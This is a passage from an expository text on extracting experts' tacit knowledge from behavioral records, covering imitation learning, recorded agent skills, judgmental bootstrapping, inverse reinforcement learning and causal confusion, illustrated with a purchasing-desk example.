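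For the 100 large purchases, suppose that the model sees only the amount and treats them all alike. Let q be the probability it gives to getting a second approval. The sum is then

> L = 80 log q + 20 log(1 − q)

The sum is largest where its slope, 80/q − 20/(1 − q), is zero, which gives q = 0.8. With natural logarithms, L is −50.0 at q = 0.8, compared with −54.5 at q = 0.9 and −69.3 at q = 0.5. In general, if staff took an action k times out of n in some situation, the probability that maximizes L is k/n. A model with enough data and flexibility therefore learns the frequencies in the record. Real models only approximate these frequencies, because they have few examples of most situations and have to generalize from similar ones.

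### Sampling or taking the most probable action

The developers still have to decide how the model will use those probabilities. If it samples, it picks each action with the probability it has assigned, so it would get a second approval for about 80 percent of large purchases, as the staff did. If it always takes the most probable action, it would get one for every large purchase. It would likewise always take any other action that the staff took more than half the time, and never the alternatives.

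That looks like an improvement here, since the policy requires a second approval every time. But the result depends on which details the model is given. Suppose Chloe leaves early on Fridays. Of the 100 large purchases, 30 came in on Friday afternoons, and 18 of those went out without a second approval, compared with 2 of the other 70. The log records the time but not Chloe's absence. The table shows how different versions of the model would handle the same 100 purchases, with expected numbers for the versions that sample.

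| Who decides | No second approval, Friday afternoon (of 30) | No second approval, other times (of 70) | Total | Agreement with the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 18 | 2 | 20 | |
| Model sees amount, samples | 6 | 14 | 20 | 68% |
| Model sees amount, takes most probable | 0 | 0 | 0 | 80% |
| Model sees amount and time, samples | 18 | 2 | 20 | 82% |
| Model sees amount and time, takes most probable | 30 | 0 | 30 | 86% |

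The last version never gets a second approval on a Friday afternoon. The staff skipped it on 18 of those 30 orders, and the model always does what they did most often. Because this version matches the record more often than any other, a developer who tests models against past decisions would choose it, even though it breaks the policy most.

Sampling preserves how often exceptions occur but assigns them at random. The staff may have had a reason for going ahead without Chloe on those 18 Fridays, such as a factory waiting for a part. A sampling model would also skip about 18 approvals, but not necessarily for the urgent purchases.

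Language models usually have a setting between the two, called temperature. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. At T = 1, the odds of a second approval stay at 4 to 1. At T = 0.5, they become 16 to 1, or about 94 percent, and as T approaches zero the model almost always takes the most probable action. An engineer might adjust the temperature to make the model's writing less repetitive without realizing that this also changes how often the company pays a supplier on one signature.

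### Transcripts and stored cases

Companies also have large numbers of emails and chat messages, which developers can use to fine-tune a language model. Each training example pairs the conversation so far with the employee's next message. The model writes a message one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so the log-probability of the message is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. The objective is therefore the same as before, with a message as the action. Developers usually leave the other person's words out of the sum so that the model learns to write Ana's replies and not her suppliers' messages.

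Where the transcripts offer no example, the model falls back on general habits from its earlier training. The transcripts don't include the drafts Ana deleted or anything people settled in person. If Chloe tends to write "Fine, as discussed" after talking to Ben in the corridor, the training data will contain the request and her reply but not the discussion, so the model could learn to give the same reply when no discussion has taken place.

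Another approach keeps the past cases in a store and leaves the model's weights unchanged. Software converts each case into a list of numbers, so that similar cases get similar lists. When a new purchase arrives, the software finds the few closest cases and adds them to the model's instructions. The company can delete a bad case or check which cases the model was given before a decision, which is much harder when the cases are trained into the weights. But the frequencies in the log still affect decisions. If the model is given five large purchases drawn at random from the log and follows the majority, it will ask for a second approval about 94 percent of the time. For a $900,000 order, the closest cases will be purchases of just under $20,000, and the model may treat the order like one of them.

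### Recording a skill

In 2026, much of this work shifted to agent skills. *Inside the Skill Market* (2026) describes a skill as a folder containing a name and description, instructions, resources such as templates and examples, and sometimes scripts the agent can run. The agent uses the name and description to find a skill that fits its task, then reads and follows its instructions.

People have tried to teach computers by demonstration since the 1980s. Early macro recorders repeated the user's exact clicks and failed if a window had moved by a few pixels (Vaughan, *Record and Replay*, 2026). In the new products, a language model turns the recording into written instructions. OpenAI released one in June 2026, and Anthropic began rolling out its own in July, according to Android Authority's *Forget prompts* (2026).

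With these products, unlike with Meta's keystroke logging, the employee chooses the task and starts the recording, so the results are closer to demonstrations than to ordinary traces. The guide to OpenAI's *Record & Replay* recommends choosing workflows with stable steps and clear success criteria, and stopping before any unrelated cleanup. Recordings made this way are less likely to include messy cases.

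Both companies also ask users to supply what the screen doesn't show. OpenAI suggests editing the skill afterwards to add "hidden preferences" such as naming conventions and decision points. Anthropic, in *How to create custom skills*, advises users to talk as they work, so that the model learns why they skip a step or how they choose between options. This resembles a think-aloud session, with a language model in the knowledge engineer's role. It depends on the microphone, and Garg, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) warn in *SHOWTELLARENA* that missing audio can change what such a product receives.

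A single recording can't show which details belong to the rule. If Ana records purchase 413, the recording shows Ben and Chloe approving a $14,200 order. From that, the model might write a skill that requires a second approval for every order, only for large orders, or from Chloe in particular. The agent will probably follow whichever version the model writes every time, so a choice recorded once can become a universal rule even if most people never made it. The *Work2Skill* system's instructions are meant to limit this by requiring the model to add a check for the agent to perform, or state the limitation, when the evidence doesn't settle a question.

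*Work2Skill* also provides some of the best evidence that recorded skills help. The team collected 350 demonstrations, most a minute or two long. On 64 office and everyday tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 fully succeeded 23 percent of the time without a skill and 48 percent with one. On variants of the tasks, such as booking a flight to a different city on a different date, the same skills raised its success rate from 38 to 47 percent. Each task came with an official test of success, which a purchasing desk doesn't have. The system's own final check verifies that a skill has the right structure, but not that it is correct.

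### COLLEAGUE.SKILL

*COLLEAGUE.SKILL* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that starts from what a person has already written. The system, from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, was originally designed to preserve a departing teammate's knowledge. The user enters a name, an optional short profile, and the colleague's chats, emails, documents or screenshots, which the system can collect from workplace apps such as Slack and Feishu.

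A language model then writes two files from the material. One covers the person's work, including their procedures, standards and rules of thumb, and the other covers how they communicate. For an engineer who reviews code, the work file might list authentication and input validation as checks to make before less important ones. The software combines the two files into a skill, but an agent can also use the work file alone, which seems wise when a company needs Ana's knowledge of suppliers but not her tone.

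Users can correct the result in plain language, for example by writing "she would push back here". When a correction concerns behavior, the system records the scene, the wrong response and the right one, then rebuilds the skill and keeps the old version so users can restore it. These corrections reintroduce elicitation, though the person making them may not be the colleague being modeled. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that corrections can add the editor's bias or make a disputed point look settled.

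It can also be hard to tell whether a rule in the file came from the colleague or from the language model's general knowledge. *mimeo* (2026) describes a similar system for public experts and compares it with COLLEAGUE.SKILL. The mimeo software checks longer quotations against the source text and drops any that don't match, while the published description of COLLEAGUE.SKILL doesn't report checking each quotation. Even a perfect match would show only that the colleague once wrote the words, perhaps about an unusual case.

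By late May 2026, the project's public gallery listed 215 skills from 165 contributors. Zhou and colleagues don't claim that the skills reproduce anyone faithfully or improve anyone's work, and they say that showing either would take separate studies. One such study could compare the problems a skill finds in new code with those that the person it is based on would have found.

The record also depends on what people agree to share. In *When My Skill Becomes Agent Skill*, Song, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had 61 professionals do simulated tasks, then had a language model draft a skill from their finished work, written reasoning and conversations with simulated coworkers. Among those who let AI systems reuse their material, fewer shared the conversations than the finished work or the reasoning, partly because of sensitive information. Conversations in the corridor are never recorded, and a company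 that asks permission to use written ones may lose some of those too.

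## What behavior reveals that experts cannot say

Even a record with gaps like these can contain knowledge that the people who made it could not have stated. When the trauma surgeons described a procedure unaided, they left out most of their decision steps, but they presumably took those steps when they operated.

Psychologists were learning from such records long before language models existed. In judgmental bootstrapping, a researcher fits a simple formula to an expert's past decisions and then uses it to judge new cases. (The statistical technique called bootstrapping is unrelated.) This is about the simplest form of imitation learning, and the formula often judges slightly better than the expert it copies.

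### A clinician and a copy of the clinician

Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, used the records of 861 psychiatric patients whose diagnosis was clearly either psychosis or neurosis. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists had rated how psychotic each patient seemed, using only 11 scores from a personality questionnaire. For each clinician, Goldberg found the weighted sum of the 11 scores that came closest to that clinician's own ratings. He did not use the diagnoses to choose the weights.

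Goldberg then compared the clinicians and their formulas with the diagnoses. On average, the clinicians' ratings had a correlation of 0.28 with the diagnosis and the formulas had 0.31, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The difference is small but consistent, since 86 percent of the formulas predicted the diagnosis better than the clinician they were based on. When Goldberg built the formulas from a tenth of the cases and tested them on the rest, they still did better in 72 percent of the comparisons.

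His explanation was that a clinician "has his days". A rating can be written as a signal plus noise:

> J = S + N

J is the rating. S, the signal, is the part that depends on the patient's scores and would be the same every time. N, the noise, is everything else, such as boredom or tiredness. Suppose the noise has no relation to the signal or to Y, the true diagnosis. It then spreads the ratings out without bringing them any closer to the diagnosis, which lowers the correlation:

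> corr(J, Y) = corr(S, Y) × SD(S) / SD(J), where SD(J)² = SD(S)² + SD(N)²

SD is the standard deviation, a measure of spread. Any noise makes SD(S)/SD(J) less than 1, so a formula that recovers the signal will predict better than the judge.

In Goldberg's data this fraction was about 0.77. Multiplying the formulas' 0.31 by 0.77 gives 0.24, yet the clinicians managed 0.28. Some of what looked like noise must have been sound judgment that a weighted sum could not express. Goldberg's equation for the formula's advantage allows for this:

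> advantage = m(1 − R) − C √(1 − E²) √(1 − R²)

Here m is the formula's correlation with the diagnosis (0.31), R is its correlation with the clinician's ratings (0.77), and E is the highest possible correlation between any weighted sum of the scores and the diagnosis (0.46). C measures whether the clinician's departures from the formula carried valid information about the diagnosis. It is the correlation between what remains of the ratings and what remains of the diagnoses after subtracting the best weighted sum from each (0.08). With these averages, the formula gains about 0.07 from consistency and loses about 0.05 by discarding real judgment. In a job where more of the skill lies in recognizing unusual combinations, a formula copied from the expert could easily do worse than the expert.

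A plain weighted sum of the questionnaire scores came close to reproducing the clinicians' ratings, even though clinicians who used the questionnaire believed that the important information lay in complicated patterns among the scores. An interviewer would probably have missed this, because clinicians asked for their rules might well have described such patterns. The result suggests that the patterns mattered less to their ratings than they thought, though it doesn't prove that they were adding up scores in their heads.

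Suppose Ben rates the risk of each new supplier from 1 to 10, and gives similar suppliers a 6 on Monday and a 4 on Friday, when he is tired. A formula fitted to his ratings using only the supplier's age, size and references will give a rating somewhere in between. If the formula also includes the day of the week, it can learn to give lower ratings on Fridays, like the model in the previous section that never got a second approval on a Friday afternoon. Goldberg's formulas could leave out the effect of the clinicians' bad days partly because they had no information about which days were bad.

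The average of all 29 clinicians' ratings had a correlation of 0.35, better than the typical formula, but it requires all 29 to rate every case. Neither method removes a mistake that most of the clinicians share.

### Random weights

The formulas might have done well because they captured the experts' knowledge, or only because they were consistent. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) tests these explanations by comparing the formulas with others whose weights Dawes and a colleague, Corrigan, had picked at random. They fixed only the direction of each factor, so that a higher college grade average, for instance, always counted in a student's favor. They also tried equal weights. The table shows the average correlation with the true outcome in five studies, starting with Goldberg's.

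| What the judges predicted | Judges | Formulas copied from judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Graduate students' grades (Illinois judges) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Graduate students' grades (Oregon judges) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Professors' later ratings of students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Values the experimenters gave to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

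The formulas copied from the judges beat them in every study, but clearly beat random weights only in the last. Equal weights beat the formulas in every study. Most of the improvement therefore came from combining the same facts in the same way each time, not from how the experts weighed them. Dawes and Corrigan thought the trick was to know "what variables to look at and then know how to add".

This weakens the case for bootstrapping as a way to recover tacit knowledge. In a short interview, the head of the purchasing desk could probably name the facts that matter about a supplier, and a spreadsheet could do the adding. There is still a strong case for replacing a tired expert with a formula, wherever its weights come from.

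Dawes knew of one published exception to the finding that formulas copied from experts' judgments predict better than the experts themselves. Forty-three bank loan officers judged which 30 of 60 firms would go bankrupt within three years. On average, the officers were right about 74 percent of the firms, and the formulas copied from them about 72 percent. Goldberg later reanalyzed the data after adjusting some very lopsided financial ratios, and 72 percent of the formulas beat their loan officers. So the result can depend on how an analyst prepares the data. A single ratio, assets to liabilities, was right about 80 percent of the firms and beat 31 of the 43 loan officers.

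Dawes thought people, including experts, were much better at choosing and coding information than at combining it. In one study he describes, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded what they saw, and then rated how severe each case was. The severity ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients lived, but the recorded observations did predict survival once a researcher combined them in a statistical model. A company that stores its experts' conclusions and throws away their notes may therefore be losing the more valuable information.

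The Hodgkin's model learned from how long patients lived, while Goldberg's formulas learned only from clinicians' decisions. *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* (Dawes, 1972) distinguished these two kinds of model and reported that both had beaten human judges. Outcomes are usually worth using when they are available. In Goldberg's task, a formula fitted to the patients' actual diagnoses, rather than to clinicians' decisions, reached 0.46 on new cases.

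### Customer support

A modern system can use records of both behavior and outcomes. In *The Economics of Generative AI*, Brynjolfsson and Li (2024) describe their study with Lindsey Raymond of 5,179 technical customer support staff, about 1,300 of whom got an assistant based on a language model. Its developers had trained it on millions of examples of successful and unsuccessful conversations. During chats with customers, the assistant suggested replies that staff could use, change or ignore.

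The company introduced the assistant in phases, so the researchers could compare staff who had it with those who didn't yet. This design is weaker than random assignment but much stronger than a before-and-after comparison. Staff with the assistant resolved 14 percent more customer issues per hour on average. Within four months, they were outperforming colleagues without it who had been in the job more than twice as long.

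The fifth of staff with the least experience or the lowest earlier productivity gained the most, up to 35 percent. The top fifth gained almost nothing, and in some cases customers were slightly less satisfied with their conversations. Brynjolfsson and Li think this is because the model learned in training what the most skilled staff did and suggested it to newer staff, while the best staff mostly got suggestions to do what they already did.

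The staff also seem to have learned from the assistant. During unexpected outages, people who had been using it still did better than people who had never had it. Some of the skill had evidently passed from one group of employees to another without anyone explaining it.

This is probably the best evidence that a company can get practical value from behavioral traces at scale, but it is weaker evidence about what experts can't say. The study had no comparison group working from a handbook that the best staff helped write. Some of the gain could also have come from the language model's general fluency, which would help weak writers more than strong ones.

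The training also depended on knowing which conversations had gone well. A support desk often finds out within minutes whether it has solved a customer's problem. But a payment to a false supplier looks like a completed purchase until somebody discovers the fraud, which may take years. A model trained on the purchasing desk's records would therefore have much less reliable labels.

### Guides for tutors

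*Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to directly comparing asking experts with recording what they do. It uses data from *Bridging the Novice-Expert Gap via Models of Decision-Making* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), which collected 700 excerpts from online math tutoring sessions with children in first to fifth grade. Each excerpt ends with the child making a mistake, followed by the novice tutor's reply. Experienced teachers then wrote the replies they would have given. In one excerpt, a child said that 15 minus 6 is 11. The tutor answered, "That was a good effort." A teacher suggested starting at 15 and counting down six numbers.

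Wang and colleagues also spent several months working out how teachers decide what to say. Two teachers revised tutors' replies and met with a researcher, usually weekly, to discuss what they had noticed, how they wanted to react and why. The result, which two more teachers checked, was a guide with three steps: infer the type of error, choose a strategy, and identify the intention behind the strategy. Each step has a list of options. For example, the error may be a guess or carelessness, and the strategy may be to give a hint or simplify the question.

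Cho and colleagues treated this guide as the best experts could do by explaining themselves. They had GPT-4o, a language model, write three rival guides. It wrote the first from general knowledge, without seeing any conversations. For the second, it read 320 excerpts, each with the novice's reply and the teacher's, and extracted the teachers' thinking as a series of steps. The third used the same excerpts but had to have exactly three steps, like the teachers' guide. These three guides, the teachers' guide and no guide made up the five conditions.

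In the first experiment, GPT-4o used each guide to answer children's mistakes in 122 new excerpts. It also scored the answers from 0 to 10 for usefulness, caring and sounding human, and the researchers averaged the three scores. In the second experiment, 456 people who had never tutored math each studied either one of the guides or only some example replies, then answered five mistakes. The researchers compared these answers with the teachers' own on usefulness and caring.

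| Guide | GPT-4o's replies: points gained over no guide | Novices' replies: points below the teachers' |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.84 |
| From interviews with teachers | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| From GPT-4o's general knowledge | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| From conversations, three steps required | 0.62 | 0.46 |
| From conversations, any number of steps | 0.72 | −0.09 |

The guide drawn freely from conversations beat the interview guide by 0.246 points when GPT-4o wrote the replies and by 0.517 points when novices did. Novices who used the conversation guide scored slightly above the teachers, but the estimate is too imprecise to show that they had become equally good. When Cho and colleagues repeated the whole first experiment with two newer models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the conversation guide again beat the interview guide. The older, weaker Claude 3 Haiku wrote guides that did worse than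 the teachers' guide.

Guides based on one to three conversation excerpts led to replies that scored better than the novice tutors' but no better than the teachers'. With more excerpts, the scores rose above the teachers' and then leveled off. Cho and colleagues take this as a sign that the model was learning how the teachers made decisions, not just copying their style.

### What the tutoring experiment supports

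The study's title overstates its results. The conversation guide's advantage over the interview guide was mostly in caring, and the difference in usefulness was small and not statistically significant in either experiment. The second of the conversation guide's eight steps is to acknowledge the student's effort, and the last is to end with encouragement. In the interview guide, encouraging the student is one option in a long list. About 60 percent of the replies under the conversation guide opened with something like "Great job" or "Good try".

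Any teacher can say that children need encouragement. Cho and colleagues tested two sets of general teaching tips from college websites, and GPT-4o's replies scored about as well overall with these tips as with the conversation guide. Replies based on the tips scored at least as well on caring but worse on usefulness. When the model could search all 420 training excerpts, its guide beat the tips overall. A guide combining the tips with the interview guide might have matched the conversation guide, since the interview guide was nearly as useful and the tips were as caring, but nobody tested this.

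The interview guide was also a fairly weak baseline. It lists the options for each step but not when to choose each one. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4's replies improved considerably when it also received the choices a teacher had made for that child, and got worse when the choices were random. Much of the expertise lay in choosing among the options, and the interviewers could have asked more about that.

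The scoring raises another doubt. GPT-4o scored the teachers' own replies only about 0.04 points higher than those it wrote without a guide. Human raters found a much larger difference in the earlier study by Wang and colleagues, where recruited teachers compared replies with the original tutor's on a scale from −2 to 2, without knowing who had written them. The experienced teachers' replies averaged 1.02, and those of GPT-4 without guidance averaged 0.51. The two results aren't strictly comparable, because GPT-4o is a later model and Cho and colleagues changed the definition of usefulness to penalize giving away the answer. But if GPT-4o's scores miss much of what makes a good teacher's reply better, they can't reliably show whether a guide has captured it.

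Cho and colleagues checked the scores against those of eight people with tutoring experience, who rated 40 replies. The two sets of ratings had a rank correlation of 0.71 overall and 0.54 for usefulness. That is reasonable agreement about which replies are better, but 40 replies are too few to confirm a quarter-point difference between two guides. Scoring with Grok, another company's model, gave similar results. Neither study measured whether children learned more.

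The conversations were also very different from an ordinary log. The teachers wrote their replies on request, for pay, after training in the three-step scheme, and they labeled the error, the strategy and the intention for each reply. Their behavior was therefore partly a product of the interviews it was supposed to be an alternative to. The model also received a novice's reply and an expert's reply to the same mistake, labeled as such. The purchasing desk's log doesn't allow that comparison, because it records only what Ben did with a request.

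Like a real log, the data were incomplete. Cho and colleagues could use only 122 of the 280 excerpts they had set aside for testing, because the others did not contain enough information to work out the math problem. The tutors sometimes put the problem on a shared whiteboard, but the record covered only the chat.

The experiment produced a page of written advice. If the teachers' skill had been impossible to put into words, the model could not have put it into words either. In Collins's terms, the advice contains relational tacit knowledge, which people could state if someone made the effort. The study is good evidence that a language model can do that work cheaply, and that comparing experts' work with novices' helps. A company could ask the experts what is wrong with the page, which it can't easily do with the weights of a neural network.

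### The time of a blood test

Sometimes a record shows that an expert knew something but not what the expert knew. *Biases in electronic health record data* (Agniel, Kohane and Weber, 2018) examined how hospitals' own routines affect what their records can predict, using 272 common laboratory tests and the records of all 669,452 patients treated at two large Boston hospitals over one year. According to a later review, *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine*, the time of day at which a doctor orders a test predicts whether the patient will die, in some cases better than the test result does.

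Hospitals routinely take blood early in the morning so that the results are ready for doctors' rounds a few hours later. A test at three in the morning usually means that somebody was worried. The doctor may have noticed the patient's color or breathing, or had a feeling that would be hard to justify in an interview. The time of the order reflects that worry even if nobody recorded the reason for it.

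The amount of testing carries similar information. *Hidden in plain sight* (Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues, 2014) examined the records of 10,000 patients who had received anesthesia. Patients in the fourth class of a standard illness scale had laboratory results on five times as many days as those in the first, healthiest class.

Doctors' unspoken worry, which shows in the tests they order, is useful for prediction. A model that warns of patients likely to get worse can use it as an input alongside the test results, even if there is no record of what caused it. The predictions should stay accurate as long as doctors keep ordering tests for the same reasons.

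A system that learns by imitation to order the tests itself may order about the right number at three in the morning, but for the wrong patients, because the record doesn't include what the doctors saw. A test that software schedules for that hour also doesn't indicate that anyone is worried, but a model trained on the old records would still treat it as a sign of worry. Moving every test to the morning rounds would make such a model rate the patients as healthier, but it wouldn't improve their health.

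People can misread these patterns as well. Researchers once attributed a daily rise and fall in the blood sugar of critically ill patients to the body's internal clock. Later work found that at least part of the pattern arose because staff sampled sicker patients more often.

At the purchasing desk, Ben took 35 minutes to approve purchase 412 and 81 minutes to approve purchase 413. If he tends to hesitate over suppliers that later cause trouble, a model could use his delays to predict disputes, even if Ben can't explain what bothers him. But a model that replaces Ben and approves requests in seconds produces no such delays to learn from, and it lacks whatever made him hesitate.

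Developers can at least measure how much a model relies on such signals. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* describes a model that makes predictions from cancer patients' test results, and analyzes how much the pattern of testing contributes by itself. The purchasing desk could do something similar by removing Ben's delays from its model's inputs and checking how much worse the predictions became.

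## Reasons, prohibitions and rare exceptions that leave no record

A company can use Ben's delays to predict trouble without knowing what bothered him. But when a purchase is unlike the earlier ones, the company needs to know the reasons behind the record, because two reasons that led to the same action in every recorded case may call for different actions in the new one.

Ana might get second approvals on large purchases because she wants to prevent fraud, or because auditors check every payment above $10,000 and she wants to stay out of trouble. Either motive would produce the same rows in the log. Then a supplier offers to bill a $14,000 order as two invoices of $7,000. Ana will still want a second approver if she is worried about fraud, but she no longer needs one if she is worried about the auditors. A model trained only on the log has no basis for predicting whether she would get the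 second approval.

### Inferring goals from behavior

Computer scientists have tried to infer goals from actions. In ordinary reinforcement learning, designers write a reward function, which gives a number to each action in each situation, and a program learns to behave in ways that earn a high total. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with the behavior and looks for a reward function that would explain it. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) and identified its main difficulty, which is that many reward functions fit the same behavior. In the extreme case, a reward of zero for everything fits any log, because it makes every action equally good.

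Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward function that makes the observed behavior stand out most from the alternatives. That rules out the zero reward, but it wouldn't separate Ana's two motives, which favor the recorded actions equally. Watching her in more varied situations might separate them. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch proved in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that an observer can recover the reward function, up to a constant, after seeing someone act on it in sufficiently different environments. The proof assumes that the person chooses actions in a particular, known way, and it requires the variety that a routine log lacks. Lazzati and Metelli (2025) point out in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement* that without that variety, the reward functions that fit the old behavior can prescribe different behavior in a new setting, so a developer needs another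 criterion for choosing among them.

The method can also assign value only to what the data records. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the recorded features "inevitably miss factors the expert cared about". The purchasing log has no column for fraud, so the program might model Ana as simply preferring two names on orders above $10,000.

### Telling goals from mistakes

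So far, Ana has acted sensibly on her goals. But the desk's staff skipped the second approval on 20 of 100 large purchases, and these could be mistakes or deliberate choices. A common model of imperfect people assumes that they choose better actions more often, but not always. Applied to second approvals, it gives

> log(odds of getting a second approval) = β × D

D is how much more the staff value getting the approval than skipping it, and β is how reliably they act on what they value. The odds in the log are 80 to 20, or 4 to 1, so the product of β and D is the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39. The log doesn't determine either number separately. If β is 1, D is 1.39. If β is 0.1, D is 13.9, which describes staff who care a great deal about the approval but often slip up. If β is −1, D is −1.39, which describes staff who would prefer to skip the approval but usually do the opposite of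 what they want. Another 10,000 purchases would make the estimate of the product more precise but still wouldn't separate β from D. The last reading is implausible, but rejecting it requires knowledge of people that the log doesn't contain.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a much more general version of this. They describe a person as a reward function R and a planner p, which turns R into behavior and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. If the observed behavior is π, any pair with p(R) = π explains it. Every possible R is part of such a pair, because a planner can ignore R and always produce π.

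A scientist would normally prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair, and found that it doesn't solve the problem. Let −p be a planner that treats every reward as its negative, so that (−p)(R) = p(−R). Then

> (−p)(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R) = π

The reversed pair fits the behavior perfectly, and its program is only slightly longer. The explanation that staff want to prevent fraud and are fairly good at it is therefore hardly simpler than the explanation that they want fraud and are very bad at bringing it about.

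Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that some empty explanations, such as that people want to do exactly what they did, are simpler than any sensible account of their goals and biases. This claim is less secure, because human behavior is itself complicated, and a sensible account, though long, might be the shortest way to generate it. Physicists face a similar difficulty when they divide the history of the universe into laws and starting conditions, and a preference for simplicity seems to have worked well for them. Even if the sensible account were the simplest, the reversed pair would be almost as simple.

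People nevertheless judge each other's goals every day and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. The two researchers hope that a machine given a few such assumptions could infer the rest from enough data.

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) tests whether a program can learn people's biases from their behavior. In its example, a graduate student starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. A program that assumes people plan well, apart from random errors, can't detect that the student underestimated the work. In the experiments, simulated people with various biases moved around a grid toward rewards. The program assumed that each person planned in the same way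 across similar tasks. It also either assumed that their planning was close to optimal or was given their goals for some of the tasks.

Shah and colleagues found that learning how people plan could lead to better guesses about their goals than assuming the wrong bias. But the program had to use a neural network in place of an exact planning calculation, and the network's inaccuracies worsened the guesses far more than the learning improved them. They recommended combining data with what psychologists know about human biases. That knowledge is incomplete, and Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, stress that every method of this kind needs a model of how preferences lead to behavior, although the true relationship is very complex. It is even harder to model for new employees, whose early choices partly reflect what they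 haven't learned yet. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, proved guarantees for inferring a learner's goals in some settings and showed that in others no guarantee is possible.

At the purchasing desk, modest assumptions are probably enough to rule out absurd readings, such as that the company favors fraud. But they don't settle whether the 20 missing approvals were oversights or sensible decisions to keep a factory running. The head of the desk could probably explain in a minute, though the explanation might be a plausible story made up afterwards.

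Some companies that sell learning by observation acknowledge its limits. In *The Digital Apprentice*, Weber and Taneja (2026) describe a system from their firm, Pheo, that tries to learn professionals' methods by watching them. They call this an "ill-posed inverse mapping" because many accounts of the work fit any finite set of observations. To address this, they limit the system to text-based work, where they think there are fewer possibilities, and require a person's authorization before the agent gets more freedom.

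### Cues that accompany a decision

Imitation learning copies actions without having to infer anyone's goals, but a model can learn to predict an action from something that accompanies it without causing it. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with two models that learn to drive from the same recordings. The first model's input includes the windshield and the dashboard, where a light comes on when the driver brakes. The second model's input includes only the windshield. The first model learns to brake when the light is on, which matches the recordings well. On the road, however, the light comes on only if the model brakes, so nothing prompts the model to start braking when a pedestrian steps out. The second model drives better despite having less information.

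De Haan and colleagues produced the same effect in the video game Pong by printing the player's previous move in a corner of the screen. Models given this information predicted an expert's moves better in recordings they hadn't trained on, but played worse. De Haan and colleagues also cite results from a realistic driving simulator. A model that received the car's recent path and the current view had a lower prediction error on held-out recordings than one that received only the current view (0.83 against 0.99). But it drove about half as far and averaged more collisions (6.5 against 3.4), though the collision counts varied widely.

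The purchasing data could easily contain a signal that, like the brake light, results from the decision it seems to predict. This would happen if the software marked a request "awaiting second approval" as soon as Ana asked for one, and the developers included that mark in the training data. A model that relied on the mark would match the staff on all 100 large purchases, compared with 86 for the best version in the earlier table, so any test against past decisions would favor it. But if the company then gave the model Ana's job, the mark would appear only after the model asked for a second approval, and the model would ask only when the mark was already there. Second approvals would fall from 80 per 100 large purchases to none.

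A careful developer would notice that the mark comes after the decision and remove it. Other cues are harder to spot. If nearly all the large purchases in the log were machine parts, the model might link second approvals to machine parts rather than to the amount. This would work until someone ordered $15,000 worth of office furniture, when the model would miss the need for a second approval.

De Haan and colleagues propose fixing this by training a model that can run on any subset of its inputs, then finding the subset that contains the real causes. Developers can let versions that use different subsets act and compare how well they do, or ask the expert what to do in the situations where the versions disagree most. On two simple control tasks, letting the versions act identified the true causes within tens of trials. Asking the expert also worked on those tasks but not on the Atari games,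 and the team hadn't yet tried either approach on realistic driving. A purchasing desk would probably still prefer to ask the expert, since the versions would spend money if allowed to act.

Later work has not settled the matter. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) addresses one common version of the problem, in which a model with access to recent history learns to repeat the previous action. According to *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026), researchers have needed either a separate fix for each version or repeated access to the expert, and nobody has shown that a fix for one version works on another. Some researchers reject the causal diagnosis and blame a feedback loop, in which the model's own actions lead it into situations that are rare in the recordings. If they are right, developers should collect more examples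 of unusual situations and worry less about removing cues. Under either explanation, a high score on past decisions is weak evidence that the model will do the job well.

### High scores and disappointing tools

Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf (2021), in *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?*, followed the managers of a large US hospital's radiology department for 11 months in 2019 as they evaluated five AI tools for reading medical images. Developers had trained and tested the tools against "ground truth" labels, the answers they treated as correct, which often came from experts' judgments. The reported accuracy was high. A tool that estimated a child's bone age from a hand x-ray scored 0.989 on a measure where 1 is perfect. Yet none of the five met expectations in the hospital's own trials, and one manager called the brain tumor tool's outlines "atrocious".

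The managers then looked at how the experts had produced the labels. For one breast cancer tool, the experts had judged each mammogram without seeing the patient's earlier images, so that people and software would have the same information. Radiologists regard skipping the earlier images as malpractice. Lebovitz and colleagues use "know-what" for the experts' conclusions and "know-how" for the practices radiologists use to reach a conclusion they can act on. The labels contained only the know-what. Similarly, the purchasing log records that Ben approved a supplier but not that he looked up its address first.

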